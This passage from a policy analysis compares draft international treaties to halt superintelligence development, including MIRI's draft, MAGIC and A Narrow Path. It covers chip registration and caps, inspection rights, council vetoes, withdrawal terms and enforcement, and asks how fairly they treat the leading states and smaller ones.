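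How much hardware this would idle depends on how good the monitoring is when the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues think today's remote methods are too easy to bypass, so each site would probably need continuous on-site monitoring or have to shut down until better technology arrived. A state could therefore register hardware and still be unable to use it. Military and intelligence sites could get less intrusive checks, which would leave commercial data centres with more of the inconvenience.

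Article VI extends the tracking to new chips, from the factory to the declared facility where they are installed. A plant that inspectors can't yet monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they can. The agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could also limit the total number of AI chips produced each year, to prevent a state from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement. The limit should allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion", but the draft gives no figure.

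Even a generous reading of "modest" would mean a large cut in chip production. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, about 12 million of them were added in the latest year. If chips last five years, a fifth of the stock, or 3.4 million, would need replacing each year, so a limit that allowed only replacement would cut production by about 70%.

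The draft would limit the world's total but doesn't say how to divide it among countries. If every owner could replace its old chips but add few more, the present distribution would last. That would disadvantage countries that have planned data centres but not yet built them. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. China would have a similar complaint about chip factories. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A split based on current output would preserve that gap, though China could veto any limit it disliked.

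### What the other drafts ask of existing chips

None of the other three drafts sets a required reduction in existing chips.

MAGIC's moratorium would work mainly through cloud companies. In 2023 almost anyone could buy advanced AI chips without anyone tracking them, so Hausenloy and colleagues also want members to build a "chip directory". Companies could keep their chips and use them for smaller models. In some versions of the plan, MAGIC would add a "compute bank", a central stock of computing power that outsiders could use remotely under supervision.

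ControlAI's brief for *A Narrow Path* would require a compute licence for data centres with at least the capacity of about 96 H100 chips. It doesn't limit how many chips a country can have, but a data centre that was refused a licence would presumably have to close or shrink.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty asks for reports on chip sales and purchases, backed by customs and financial data. It also envisages adding components that would let authorities track chips after sale, once researchers have made such components work. Scholefield and colleagues note that states might then have to retrofit or phase out hardware already in circulation, which could be expensive for current owners. But states could replace the hardware they phase out and end up with as much computing power as before.

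Stricter hardware rules exist outside the four drafts. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry, production quotas and limits built into the chips. One figure they mention for cluster capacity is 10^20 operations a second, more than 6,000 times MIRI's threshold. A rule at that level would apply only to clusters of about 100,000 H100s or more, so most countries would have nothing to declare.

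### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, from customs records and domestic production data, that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for all other states. The American share is still growing and reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese article on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

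China's share of chips depends a good deal on how they are counted. It has about 18% by number, 何 reports, but its chips are weaker on average. A rule that counted chips would therefore burden China more than MIRI's, which counts H100-equivalents. An older Epoch AI estimate, based on known clusters in May 2025, gave China 15% and the United States about three-quarters. Another Epoch AI estimate, which counts by owner instead of location and leaves out smuggled chips, gave Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025.

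China would find it awkward to register its smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of the country's computing power. China would have to list hardware whose arrival broke American export rules, or leave it out and start the agreement with a violation. Other countries' trade records might expose the omission. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports.

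The country that hosts a data centre may also not be the one that benefits from it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers can use many of these machines from another country. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and some of it is outside the United States. MIRI's draft assigns the duties by jurisdiction, so a Microsoft data centre in France would go on the French register.

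### An illustration: three ways to treat the stock

The following illustration uses two cuts that no draft proposes. It starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, which thinks about 16 million of them were running. At the latest national shares, the United States would have 14.4 million and China 2 million. A third, imaginary state has 1% of the total, or 200,000. The true numbers are higher by now, but the proportions matter more here.

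The first rule requires states to register and monitor all their hardware but not to give any up. The second requires every state to give up half, and the third limits each state to a million H100-equivalents. The dollar values use the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100s, and probably overstate the cost because newer chips offer more computing power for the money.

| Rule | United States | China | Mid-sized state |
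|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring, no cut | Registers 14.4 million, loses none | Registers 2 million, loses none | Registers 200,000, loses none |
| Equal cut of 50% | Loses 7.2 million ($225 billion) | Loses 1 million ($31 billion) | Loses 100,000 ($3 billion) |
| Ceiling of 1 million | Loses 13.4 million, or 93% ($419 billion) | Loses 1 million, or 50% ($31 billion) | Loses none, may add 800,000 |

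Monitoring alone is closest to MIRI's draft. It leaves the United States with seven times as much computing power as China, but the United States could still lose the use of many chips under the power-off rule. If inspectors couldn't verify a fifth of the American stock at the start, 2.9 million H100-equivalents would be switched off, more than China has in total.

Halving every state's chip capacity sounds fair because each gives up the same percentage. The United States would lose the most hardware but keep the same proportional lead. A mid-sized state would have the best reason to object, because it would lose half its capacity even if it had never trained a frontier model. It might use those chips to run a health service or a weather model.

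China would lose as much under the ceiling as under the equal cut, but it would surely prefer the ceiling because that would make it equal to the United States. The United States would lose almost everything it has built since 2022. If the ceiling were 2 million, China would lose nothing and the United States would still lose 86% of its stock, so both countries would have reason to negotiate hard over the exact number.

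American companies could also get around the ceiling by sending their surplus chips to states below the limit and using them over the internet. Fourteen such states with room for a million more chips each could take the whole surplus. MIRI's draft includes a presumption of approval for chip sales between members, so a ceiling would need a stricter transfer rule or an order to destroy the surplus. The host states might welcome the chips at first, but object once foreign-owned chips had used up their own allowance.

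### Should states destroy the chips instead?

If every chip still exists, a government that breaks the agreement can start a large training run very soon. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft may leave too short a breakout time, which is the time between deciding to break the agreement and finishing a superintelligence. If states decommissioned both the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving others far longer to notice and intervene.

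The draft does not require states to destroy the chips, because they also do useful work. Companies need them to run the models the draft allows, and the right to own monitored chips is one of its main attractions for a state considering whether to join. Destroying the American stock in the illustration would mean writing off about $450 billion of hardware. The draft also argues that states can find the chips and check their use well enough that the extra safety from destroying them isn't clearly worth the cost. Governments would still have to find the chips in order to destroy them.

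To limit the danger, the draft would keep the chips at a few known sites. These might, for example, have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors can reach them. Other governments could monitor the sites and disable them if necessary. This is a reasonable answer if those governments would act quickly against a nuclear power. If they hesitated for a few months, knowing where the chips were would help little.

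The value of a partial cut depends on how much computation a dangerous training run takes, which nobody knows. The table gives the time for two possible sizes, one equal to Grok 4's run and one a hundred times larger. It uses the same speed per chip as the sixteen-chip calculation and assumes that all of a country's chips could work together. The real times would be longer, because the chips are spread over many sites and couldn't all work together.

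| Size of the run | 14.4 million (no cut) | 7.2 million (half) | 1 million (ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 10 hours | 20 hours | 6 days |
| 5 × 10^28 FLOP | 41 days | 81 days | 19 months |

If the smaller run is enough, neither cut gives other governments a useful warning. To make that run take ten years, a state would have to keep only about 1,600 H100-equivalents. For the United States, that is a 99.99% cut, in practice the same as destroying all its chips. If the larger run is necessary, the ceiling gives other governments well over a year, and the case for making the United States give up most of its chips is much stronger. Better training methods would shorten all of these times, and a state that had kept its chip factories could replace the missing chips while it trained.

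## Inspections: who is inspected and by whom

A government that wants to cheat can leave chips off its register or use declared chips for a banned training run. Its rivals will want to check for both. The burden of these inspections on a state depends on how many inspected sites it has and whose inspectors enter them.

Most of the sites to inspect are in the leading states. The United States and China have received about 82% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022. If inspectors divided their time in proportion to this computing power, they would spend just over four-fifths of it in those two countries.

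Inspectors could come from a rival government or an international body. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the members inspect each other in 58 of 61 mechanisms. In larger agreements, member states do the inspecting in 53% of mechanisms, a body created by the treaty in 26%, and an outside body in 21%.

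When two states inspect each other, each accepts roughly the same level of inspection it imposes. MIRI's draft aims for worldwide membership but takes most of its named inspectors from the United States and China, so nearly all members would receive inspectors without having a right to send any.

### Two governments' inspectors in every country

If a Brazilian university wants to train a model with slightly more than 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, Brazil first reports the run to the agreement's technical body. Inspectors representing the United States and China then have to visit the site, check that the code uses only whitelisted techniques, and approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes, and Article IV doesn't set a deadline or require a reason. Once training starts, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause if it sees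 worrying behaviour.

A run of this size costs about $10,000, so sending officials from Washington and Beijing could cost as much as the training. The technical body may grant a presumption of approval for work it considers safe, such as medical technology, and would probably have to do so often.

The same rule would let a Chinese official in California stop an American company's mid-sized run, and an American official in Hangzhou stop a Chinese one. That is a lot for either government to accept, but each would at least get the same power over the other, while Brazil would have no say over runs in either country.

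Article IX would also let American and Chinese officials interview anyone who has done restricted research or works in a related field. The researcher's own government may sit in to prevent misconduct. The two governments could also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, including former AI research organisations. For example, a Chinese auditor might be placed at OpenAI, an American one at DeepSeek, and both at Mistral in Paris.

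An earlier version, Article IX of *If Anyone Builds It*, took these auditors from a proposed international agency, the ISIA. Scher and colleagues now expect the United States and China to insist on verification based on their own analysis. This explains why each would want inspectors in the other's territory, but it is a weaker reason for replacing neutral auditors in Paris, since both governments could still have checked the auditors' findings against their own intelligence.

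The wording on chips is more open. Articles V and VII provide for "the Parties" to monitor with cameras, power measurements and on-site inspectors, coordinated by the technical body. A Brazilian inspector could in principle work at a data centre in Texas, but the draft gives Brazil no right to send one.

Taiwan is probably the most awkward case. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. However, the nuclear inspectors work for an international agency, whereas under Article IV a monitored training run in Taiwan would need an inspector representing the government in Beijing, which claims the island as its territory.

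### Where the findings go

The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, including chip registers, monitoring data and inspection results. Other members have no such right, but the Executive Council can invite states of its choice to its discussions and show them sensitive information.

Who receives the monitoring data could matter more to the chip-making states than the inspections themselves. Dutch export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, but if the technical body monitored ASML's factories, the data it collected would go to China as well as the United States.

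The draft requires the technical body to protect commercial secrets. Article XIII also denies members access to models they did not train, unless the owner agrees. Both provisions are hard to reconcile with the duty to pass on everything. If a French company gave the technical body a copy of its model, one article seems to require the body to send that copy to two foreign governments, and another seems to forbid it.

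### An inspection that the suspect can veto

Routine monitoring covers declared sites. For hidden sites, the draft relies on challenge inspections, which any member may request if it has credible information. The council must approve the inspection by consensus, and the host then has 24 hours to open the site. Until it opens, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. This would prevent anyone from removing ten thousand chips unnoticed, although an operator would still have time to delete many files.

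The approval process for inspections is a problem because the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and Article X doesn't exclude a member from voting on an inspection of its own territory.

| Suspected site | State that asks | Who must agree | Can the host vote against it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | United States | United States and China | Yes |
| United States | China | United States and China | Yes |
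| United States | Brazil | United States and China | Yes |
| Brazil | United States | United States and China | No |

Under this wording, a leading state could block any challenge inspection of itself or an ally. Brazil could only object to particular inspectors, since the host and the requesting state must both accept the team. Adding members to the council would make the problem worse, because each new member could also block inspections of its own sites.

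The commentary on Article X doesn't address this. It may be an oversight, because the draft requires consensus for all of the council's active decisions. But the rule fails in the case that worries Scher and colleagues most, a secret project in one of the two leading states. They describe challenge inspections as critical because, without a credible threat of detection, each side may fear that the other will cheat. A refusal would at least be a warning, and the rival could respond in other ways, but without knowing what was in the building.

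The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as their model, handles this better. Under it, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it, and the suspected state has no vote. The United States and China both accepted that rule when they joined.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, scores how intensive verification is in arms treaties on six factors, including the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors and how automatically a check begins. MIRI's draft would probably score very high on access but low on independence and automaticity.

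The limit on challenge inspections also favours large countries. Unless the council changes it, inspectors may carry out at most 20 a year in one member's territory, whether that member is the United States or Luxembourg. A country with hundreds of large industrial sites could hide a data centre among them, and inspectors could check only a small share of the sites each year.

The United States and the Soviet Union argued over a similar number in the early 1960s, during talks on a nuclear test ban. Washington wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow offered about three. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit, but visits also gave opportunities for espionage. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept.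 The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left out underground tests. MIRI's figure of 20 is likewise a guess, and Washington and Beijing might well deadlock over it.

### Lighter checks for sensitive sites

Intelligence agencies and armed forces also own large computers, some of which have nothing to do with AI. Article VII allows more automated monitoring of these sites, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when they enter. The technical body would still need enough information to rule out forbidden training.

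Scher and colleagues reasonably worry that different rules for different sites could hurt the agreement if members see them as unfair. Any member could ask for lighter inspections, but the leading states would probably benefit most because they have most of the computing power and very large military and intelligence services. A small state whose only big data centre belongs to a university would get the full inspection.

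The lighter checks would also pose a security problem, because they would apply where a secret project would be hardest to detect by other means. The same commentary concedes that a state may be unable to gather intelligence on what a rival does inside its military facilities. If a leading state could also veto a challenge inspection there, its rival would depend mainly on automated equipment, satellites and informers.

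To encourage people to report violations, the draft protects them from dismissal and prosecution, cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop them, and has members offer asylum to them and their families. In practice this may expose the United States more than China, since an American engineer can usually contact a foreign organisation or leave the country more easily.

### Inspectors in the other drafts

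Besides chip tracking, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty provides for remote monitoring of data centres and their electricity use, and for routine or challenge inspections. Scholefield and colleagues think it "may be beneficial" for an international institution to carry out the inspections, because this could reduce both suspicion between states and the risk of conflict. For a country such as Brazil, this is a clear improvement on MIRI's draft, because the same organisation would inspect both Brazil and the United States.

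The neutral inspectors could count chips and read electricity meters, but probably only the developer's own national institute could examine a model's inner workings. In that case, the inspectors could confirm that an American company had trained a very large model, but not whether it was dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues also don't specify who could order a challenge inspection, so their treaty avoids the veto problem only by leaving that question open.

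MAGIC relies on "mutual verification" by its members. Hausenloy and colleagues compare this to proposals for an IAEA for AI, whose inspectors might need physical access to data centres, and suggest that an international body could audit large training runs that data centres disclose. They don't say who would send inspectors, how often or on what evidence. Much would depend on cloud companies' records. In 2023 those companies were mostly American, so foreign governments would have had to trust companies such as Amazon and Microsoft or demand access to their computers.

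Under *A Narrow Path*, international oversight does not begin until Phase 1, so at the start each leading state's regulator would inspect that state's own companies. States would find this easier to accept than inspection by a rival's officials, but it would reassure the rival much less. The participant who tested the plan against Chinese politics suggested that an international body could gain access tactfully by supplying local officials with equipment and training, and observing them while it did so.

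*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* goes furthest towards equality. It would concentrate most frontier computing power in a small number of secure facilities, where an international organisation and individual member states could monitor and halt the work. Brazil, for example, could look inside facilities used by the United States. The leading states would probably find this the hardest arrangement to accept, because every additional government with access could steal a model.

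### Which checks would work now

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes a low-tech method in which inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Finding undeclared chips is harder, and how hard depends heavily on how many are in one place.

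The table shows how Scher and colleagues rate several methods for international verification. The power figures use their estimate of 700 watts per H100, roughly the consumption of an average American home, and leave out cooling.

| H100-equivalents in one place | Power | Satellites | Electricity data | Inspections | Sales records and whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
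| 10,000 | 7 MW | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | Some use | No use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 100 | 70 kW | No use | No use | Very useful | Very useful |
| 16 | 11 kW | No use | No use | Some use | Very useful |

A site with 100,000 chips needs transmission lines visible even in public satellite images. Its owner could disguise it as an aluminium smelter, which uses a comparable amount of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest visiting all the smelters. Sixteen chips use only about as much power as a fast home charger for an electric car, so satellite images won't reveal them, and inspectors need a tip about which building to enter.

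Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Scher acknowledged in his 2025 talk that distinguishing harmless from dangerous AI activity is difficult. Detecting the training of a new model is much easier than telling whether an existing one is helping with forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues think tamper-resistant monitoring built into chips would take another two to five years to develop, although retrofitting existing chips might then take only one or two years. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are somewhat more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, even though their assumptions about technology and politics are pessimistic. They conclude that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, for example by installing purpose-built verification hardware.

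*If you can't trust, then verify* describes how such equipment could protect the operator's secrets. One computer receives all the output files but can only calculate a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A second computer, the auditor, reruns a small sample of the jobs and compares the hashes. It can also check the contents, for example for bomb-making instructions. All of this happens inside a secure environment, and the auditor sends out only a signed message that the job complied with the treaty and that the inputs reproduced the recorded output.

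A small sample can be enough. Suppose the auditor rechecks one job in a thousand, and a company disguises a banned training run as 5,000 ordinary chatbot jobs, each of which would fail the recheck. The chance that the auditor misses all of them is

(1 − 0.001)^5000 ≈ 0.7%.

This works only for traffic that passes through the equipment. A company could connect other chips by a hidden cable, so someone would still have to inspect the building. Both sides would also have to trust whoever made the auditor.

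### What other states could check for themselves

Other states already have some of these tools. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea have makers of chips or chipmaking machines whose sales records could help inspectors trace clusters of any size. Customs offices can compare figures to find discrepancies, such as those between Malaysia's and China's records of server shipments. Britain, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada have institutes that could help examine models. Marta Ziosi and her co-authors, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, recommend regional institutes for states without their own. Most countries lack an intelligence service able to find a hidden cluster in China or the United States. MIRI's draft also wouldn't let them make up for this by reading what the two leaders' inspectors find.

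Under that draft, the leading states would face most of the inspections and interviews, because they have most of the chips and most of the frontier researchers. But they would also choose the inspectors, see all the results and be able to veto a challenge inspection. A small state might be inspected only once a year, but it would have good reason to resent this because it could never inspect a leading state in return.

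A neutral inspectorate would remove much of that grievance, and it could be large enough for the work. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). The Centre expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of existing inspection systems. The leading states could still inspect each other's data centres, where distrust is greatest, while the international body inspected the rest of the world. If that body used equipment like the auditor, it could send the signed messages to every member, because the messages would contain no company secrets.

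## Control of the rules, withdrawal and enforcement

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could each block tighter rules, but neither could loosen the rules alone. Each would also help judge its own violations. The other drafts mostly leave enforcement to individual governments, which gives a leading state even more control over its own compliance.

### Who can change the rules

The Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the Director-General who runs the technical body. The Council needs consensus for any decision that changes the status quo. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

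The veto works well against an open attempt to weaken the agreement. If the United States wanted a higher training limit for an American company, China could refuse. But a leading state that wants looser rules may only have to block new ones, because a fixed limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. If methods still improved threefold a year despite the research restrictions, and one member vetoed every cut to the limit for three years, a training run at the limit would then achieve as much as a run 3^3 = 27 times larger would have at the start.

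In an emergency, the Director-General can immediately change the training limits, the size of covered chip clusters or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it by consensus, so a single member can end it. The draft doesn't specify whether the Director-General could then reissue the same change. A single member couldn't recall a Director-General who did this, because recall also takes consensus, but it could refuse them a second four-year term.

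Only council members pay for the agreement's regular budget, and they decide how to divide the cost. This spares poorer states an expense, but it also makes the technical body dependent on two governments for its funding. The draft has no provision for a year in which those governments can't agree on a budget.

Other members may suggest amendments through the Director-General, and the council must consider them but need not adopt any. The council sends its own proposals to every member with an explanation, and they take effect once the council agrees. The commentary by Scher and colleagues describes major revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires the support of only two of them. All members may attend a review conference every three years, but it has no stated power to change anything.

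The two leaders could therefore together raise the limit for themselves and keep it at 10^24 FLOP for everyone else. Their rivalry makes this unlikely, since each would be freeing the other to race. If they did agree, Brazil could only protest or withdraw from the treaty.

### Leaving the agreement

A member may withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Arms treaties often use this wording, which lets the state judge for itself. A much less common condition requires the state, during the notice period, to move all its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips out of its territory and into council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other states may still use force if it tries to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want high barriers to withdrawal because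 one departure could restart the race.

The imaginary mid-sized state from the chip illustration, with 200,000 H100-equivalents worth about $6 billion, would have to ship out or disable roughly 550 of them a day. That is feasible, and both council members would have reason to make sure the state finished. The state would have no vote on where its chips went. The draft doesn't mention payment or specify whether the owners could keep using the chips remotely or get them back if the state rejoined.

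A chip-making country would lose far more by withdrawing. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre process or better, which includes chips for phones and some cars. Read literally, the withdrawal article would make South Korea give up the machines behind much of its semiconductor industry if it left. Withdrawal would hardly ever be practical for South Korea, and its government would have to weigh that before joining.

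The United States would have to remove 14.4 million H100-equivalents, worth about $450 billion, at almost 40,000 a day for a year. Running them elsewhere would take ten gigawatts of power, not counting cooling. But first the council would have to approve the chips' destinations by consensus. The draft does not suspend a member that has given notice, so the United States could reject every destination China proposed until the year ran out. If the United States lost its seat instead, China alone would decide what happened to most of the world's AI computing power, which no American president would accept.

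The draft also doesn't specify what happens to a two-member council when one member leaves. If the United States left, China could presumably amend the agreement alone, since consensus would require only its own vote. The draft doesn't require a departing state to switch off its chips when it gives notice, either. The United States could finish a very large training run within weeks, so a year's notice gives little protection unless the monitoring remains effective until the last chip has gone.

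Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its nuclear programme, and sanctions didn't stop it. They mention three stronger devices that their draft leaves out:

- The United States and China could install kill switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters.
- New chips could carry locks that need regular approval from several governments.
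- Members could place key AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner's government withdrew.

Moving infrastructure abroad would give some other states leverage over the leaders, which is probably one reason the leaders would resist it. Under the current draft, a leading state that lost interest in the treaty would do better to stay and use its vetoes than to withdraw.

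### Judging and punishing a violation

Any member can accuse another of breaking the agreement. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the council, which may order extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions.

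In its summary, MIRI suggests that the council could serve as a "neutral arbitrator". The council might be neutral in a dispute between Brazil and Argentina, but if Brazil accused the United States, the arbitrators would be the United States and China, and no rule would make the United States step aside. The consensus rule that lets a leading state block a challenge inspection would also let it block a guilty verdict.

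Members can get around this by taking Protective Actions, which do not need the council's approval. The member acting needs credible evidence that a state or anyone else is trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the rules. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI facilities are a last resort. A state using force must keep harm to civilians low and publish its target and its conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime, and must stop once the threat is gone.

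These rules apply to members and non-parties alike. The draft presumes that any unauthorised training beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so a government that let a company do a single million-dollar training run above 10^24 FLOP might qualify as a target. Any response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. A non-party could fairly object that it had never accepted the limit. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and many governments would deny that a training run is one.

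Members also promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or to retaliate against it. Suppose the United States disabled a Brazilian data centre on mistaken evidence. Brazil could argue that the attack broke the rules, and the council would have to review it but could condemn the United States only with American consent. The veto therefore protects a leading state when it enforces the treaty as well as when it is suspected of violating it.

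### Against whom the threat is credible

Scher and colleagues cite UN sanctions on Iran, the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons or a Security Council veto. A mid-sized state would have good reason to take a threat of similar action seriously.

An appeal to the Security Council against the United States or China would fail, because both have a veto there. Sanctions could hurt either state, but they would also hurt whoever imposed them. Military force would mean attacking a nuclear power, and only the other leading state would have much chance of disabling so many data centres.

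Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would threaten everyone's survival. A government that believed this might risk a war to stop it, and they spell out the threat of force because they think clarity makes it a better deterrent. The threat is plausible if the evidence is clear and the danger close, but much less so for a training run at three times the limit or a few thousand undeclared chips, which is how a leading state would more likely start to cheat. Neither rival would bomb the other over such a violation, and the council couldn't impose a milder penalty without the violator's vote.

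### Why the leaders have so much control

The earlier version, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave other states far more power:

| Question | Website version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, possibly others later |
| How does it decide? | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
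| What say do other members have? | One vote each in a conference that meets at least yearly | They may make suggestions and attend reviews |
| Who pays? | All members, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members |
| Who must accept an amendment? | Every member | Every council member |

Under the website version, the fifteen-seat council can meet with ten members, and a majority of those present can approve a change to the training limit. Six governments could therefore lower the limit over American and Chinese objections, provided the agency's technical staff had proposed it. A majority could also approve an inspection of a leading state or find it in violation. The leaders would keep some protection because they could reject an amendment to the treaty itself, but every other member, including Luxembourg, would have the same power.

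According to the notes to that version, states might be unwilling to give an international agency so much authority, or might not trust it to stay independent of its "most powerful member(s)". The notes suggested that the United States and China could instead begin with a narrow agreement between themselves. The November draft adopted that idea but still invited everyone to join.

Scher and colleagues defend the change as reflecting "underlying geopolitical realities". No agreement would work without both leading states, so both would have an outsized say whatever its terms. The two would also be more willing to join if they gave up less autonomy, and two governments can revise a rule faster than a hundred can. The council could grow, and Scher and colleagues expect states with significant power or leverage over AI to bargain for seats. But adding a seat after the agreement was in force would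 probably require an amendment, so China could block Japan and the United States could block Russia. In MIRI's summary, the council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two leading states.

Critics object that this lets leading states police themselves. Mia Mottley complained at Bridgetown about a similar problem, rules made without the small states they affect. The draft cites the board that oversees nuclear inspections as the model for its council, but that board has 35 members.

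The appeal to political reality is fairly convincing for new limits, because the United States wouldn't sign a treaty that let six other governments tighten the cap on its largest industry. The appeal is weaker for verdicts on a state's own conduct, where the usual remedy is to take away the accused state's vote. On a council of two, that would leave China alone to judge the United States, or the reverse, and neither would agree to it. A fair hearing would need a larger council, with enough other states to outvote the accuser, so the two leaders would have to share some power to get a judge that either could trust.

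### Enforcement in the other drafts

MAGIC's founding paper sets out no voting or withdrawal rules. Its main penalty is the ban on exporting AI chips, which Hausenloy and colleagues extend to chip designs and chipmaking equipment. The ban would probably hurt China more than the United States, because American companies design most of the chips. Taiwan could in principle stop making chips for American companies, but it depends on American support for its security.

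Miotti and Wasil would have MAGIC enforce the global cap, which MAGIC alone may exceed. Members would have to show the international organisation that they comply. The first country to adopt the rules at home would draft the treaty. Miotti and Wasil wanted the United States and Britain to lead, so China would have had to join on terms that a rival had written.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is much easier to leave than MIRI's agreement. A state sends the UN Secretary-General a letter giving six months' notice and explaining which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it doesn't have to hand over any chips. Leaving MIRI's agreement would, on paper, cost the United States about $450 billion in hardware.

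Members promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency that would check compliance, adjust the limits and possibly lift the ban. Until the agency exists, each government would enforce the treaty at home and report its own "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, a term the treaty doesn't define. The treaty sets no voting rule for the agency or the yearly conference, and no sanctions for violators. Members would settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, and would report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, where a leading state could veto any action against itself. Because the treaty takes effect 60 days after a second state ratifies it, it could enter into force without binding either leading state.

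The summary of *A Narrow Path* doesn't include rules for voting, withdrawal or sanctions against states. If the board of GUARD, the joint project it proposes, copied the Security Council's vetoes, the United States and China could each block decisions. In the first phase, enforcement would depend on national regulators and on companies able to shut down their own systems. One reader worried that companies would delay an expensive shutdown, and suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown switch and letting companies sue if it was used needlessly. That would help if a company was reluctant to shut down, but not if its government also wanted it to continue.

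Scholefield and colleagues' Conditional AI Safety Treaty has the same weakness because it leaves each pause to the developer's own government. The US or Chinese government could also loosen the rule without an amendment by appointing testers who rarely find a risk unacceptable.

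## What other states give up and what they are offered

States that don't lead in AI would bear different burdens depending on what they make and what they want. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to open some of their most valuable factories to inspectors. A country such as India or Brazil would mostly give up plans. A state that refused to sign would have none of these duties but would struggle to buy chips.

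### Inspectors in the chip factories

MIRI's draft would have the technical body monitor every stage of AI chip production, from fabricating the processor and the fast memory beside it through testing, packaging and assembly. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few places do the work. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies, mainly South Korean, dominate production of the memory.

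The draft's precedent is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed inspections at former missile factories for thirteen years. Inspectors could weigh vehicles leaving a site, and sometimes x-ray them, but couldn't enter the site. Chips are harder to check because their purpose isn't obvious from the outside, so inspectors would probably need to see production lines or records. Scher and colleagues expect little disruption to other chip production, since specialists can distinguish an AI chip from a phone chip. TSMC might worry more about its manufacturing secrets, because the technical body would pass its findings to the US and Chinese governments.

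Members could trade AI chips with a presumption of approval, but any transfer of chip-making equipment, even within one country, would need the consent of both the United States and China. The rule is stricter for equipment because a chip lasts a few years, while a machine can produce chips for many more. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave.

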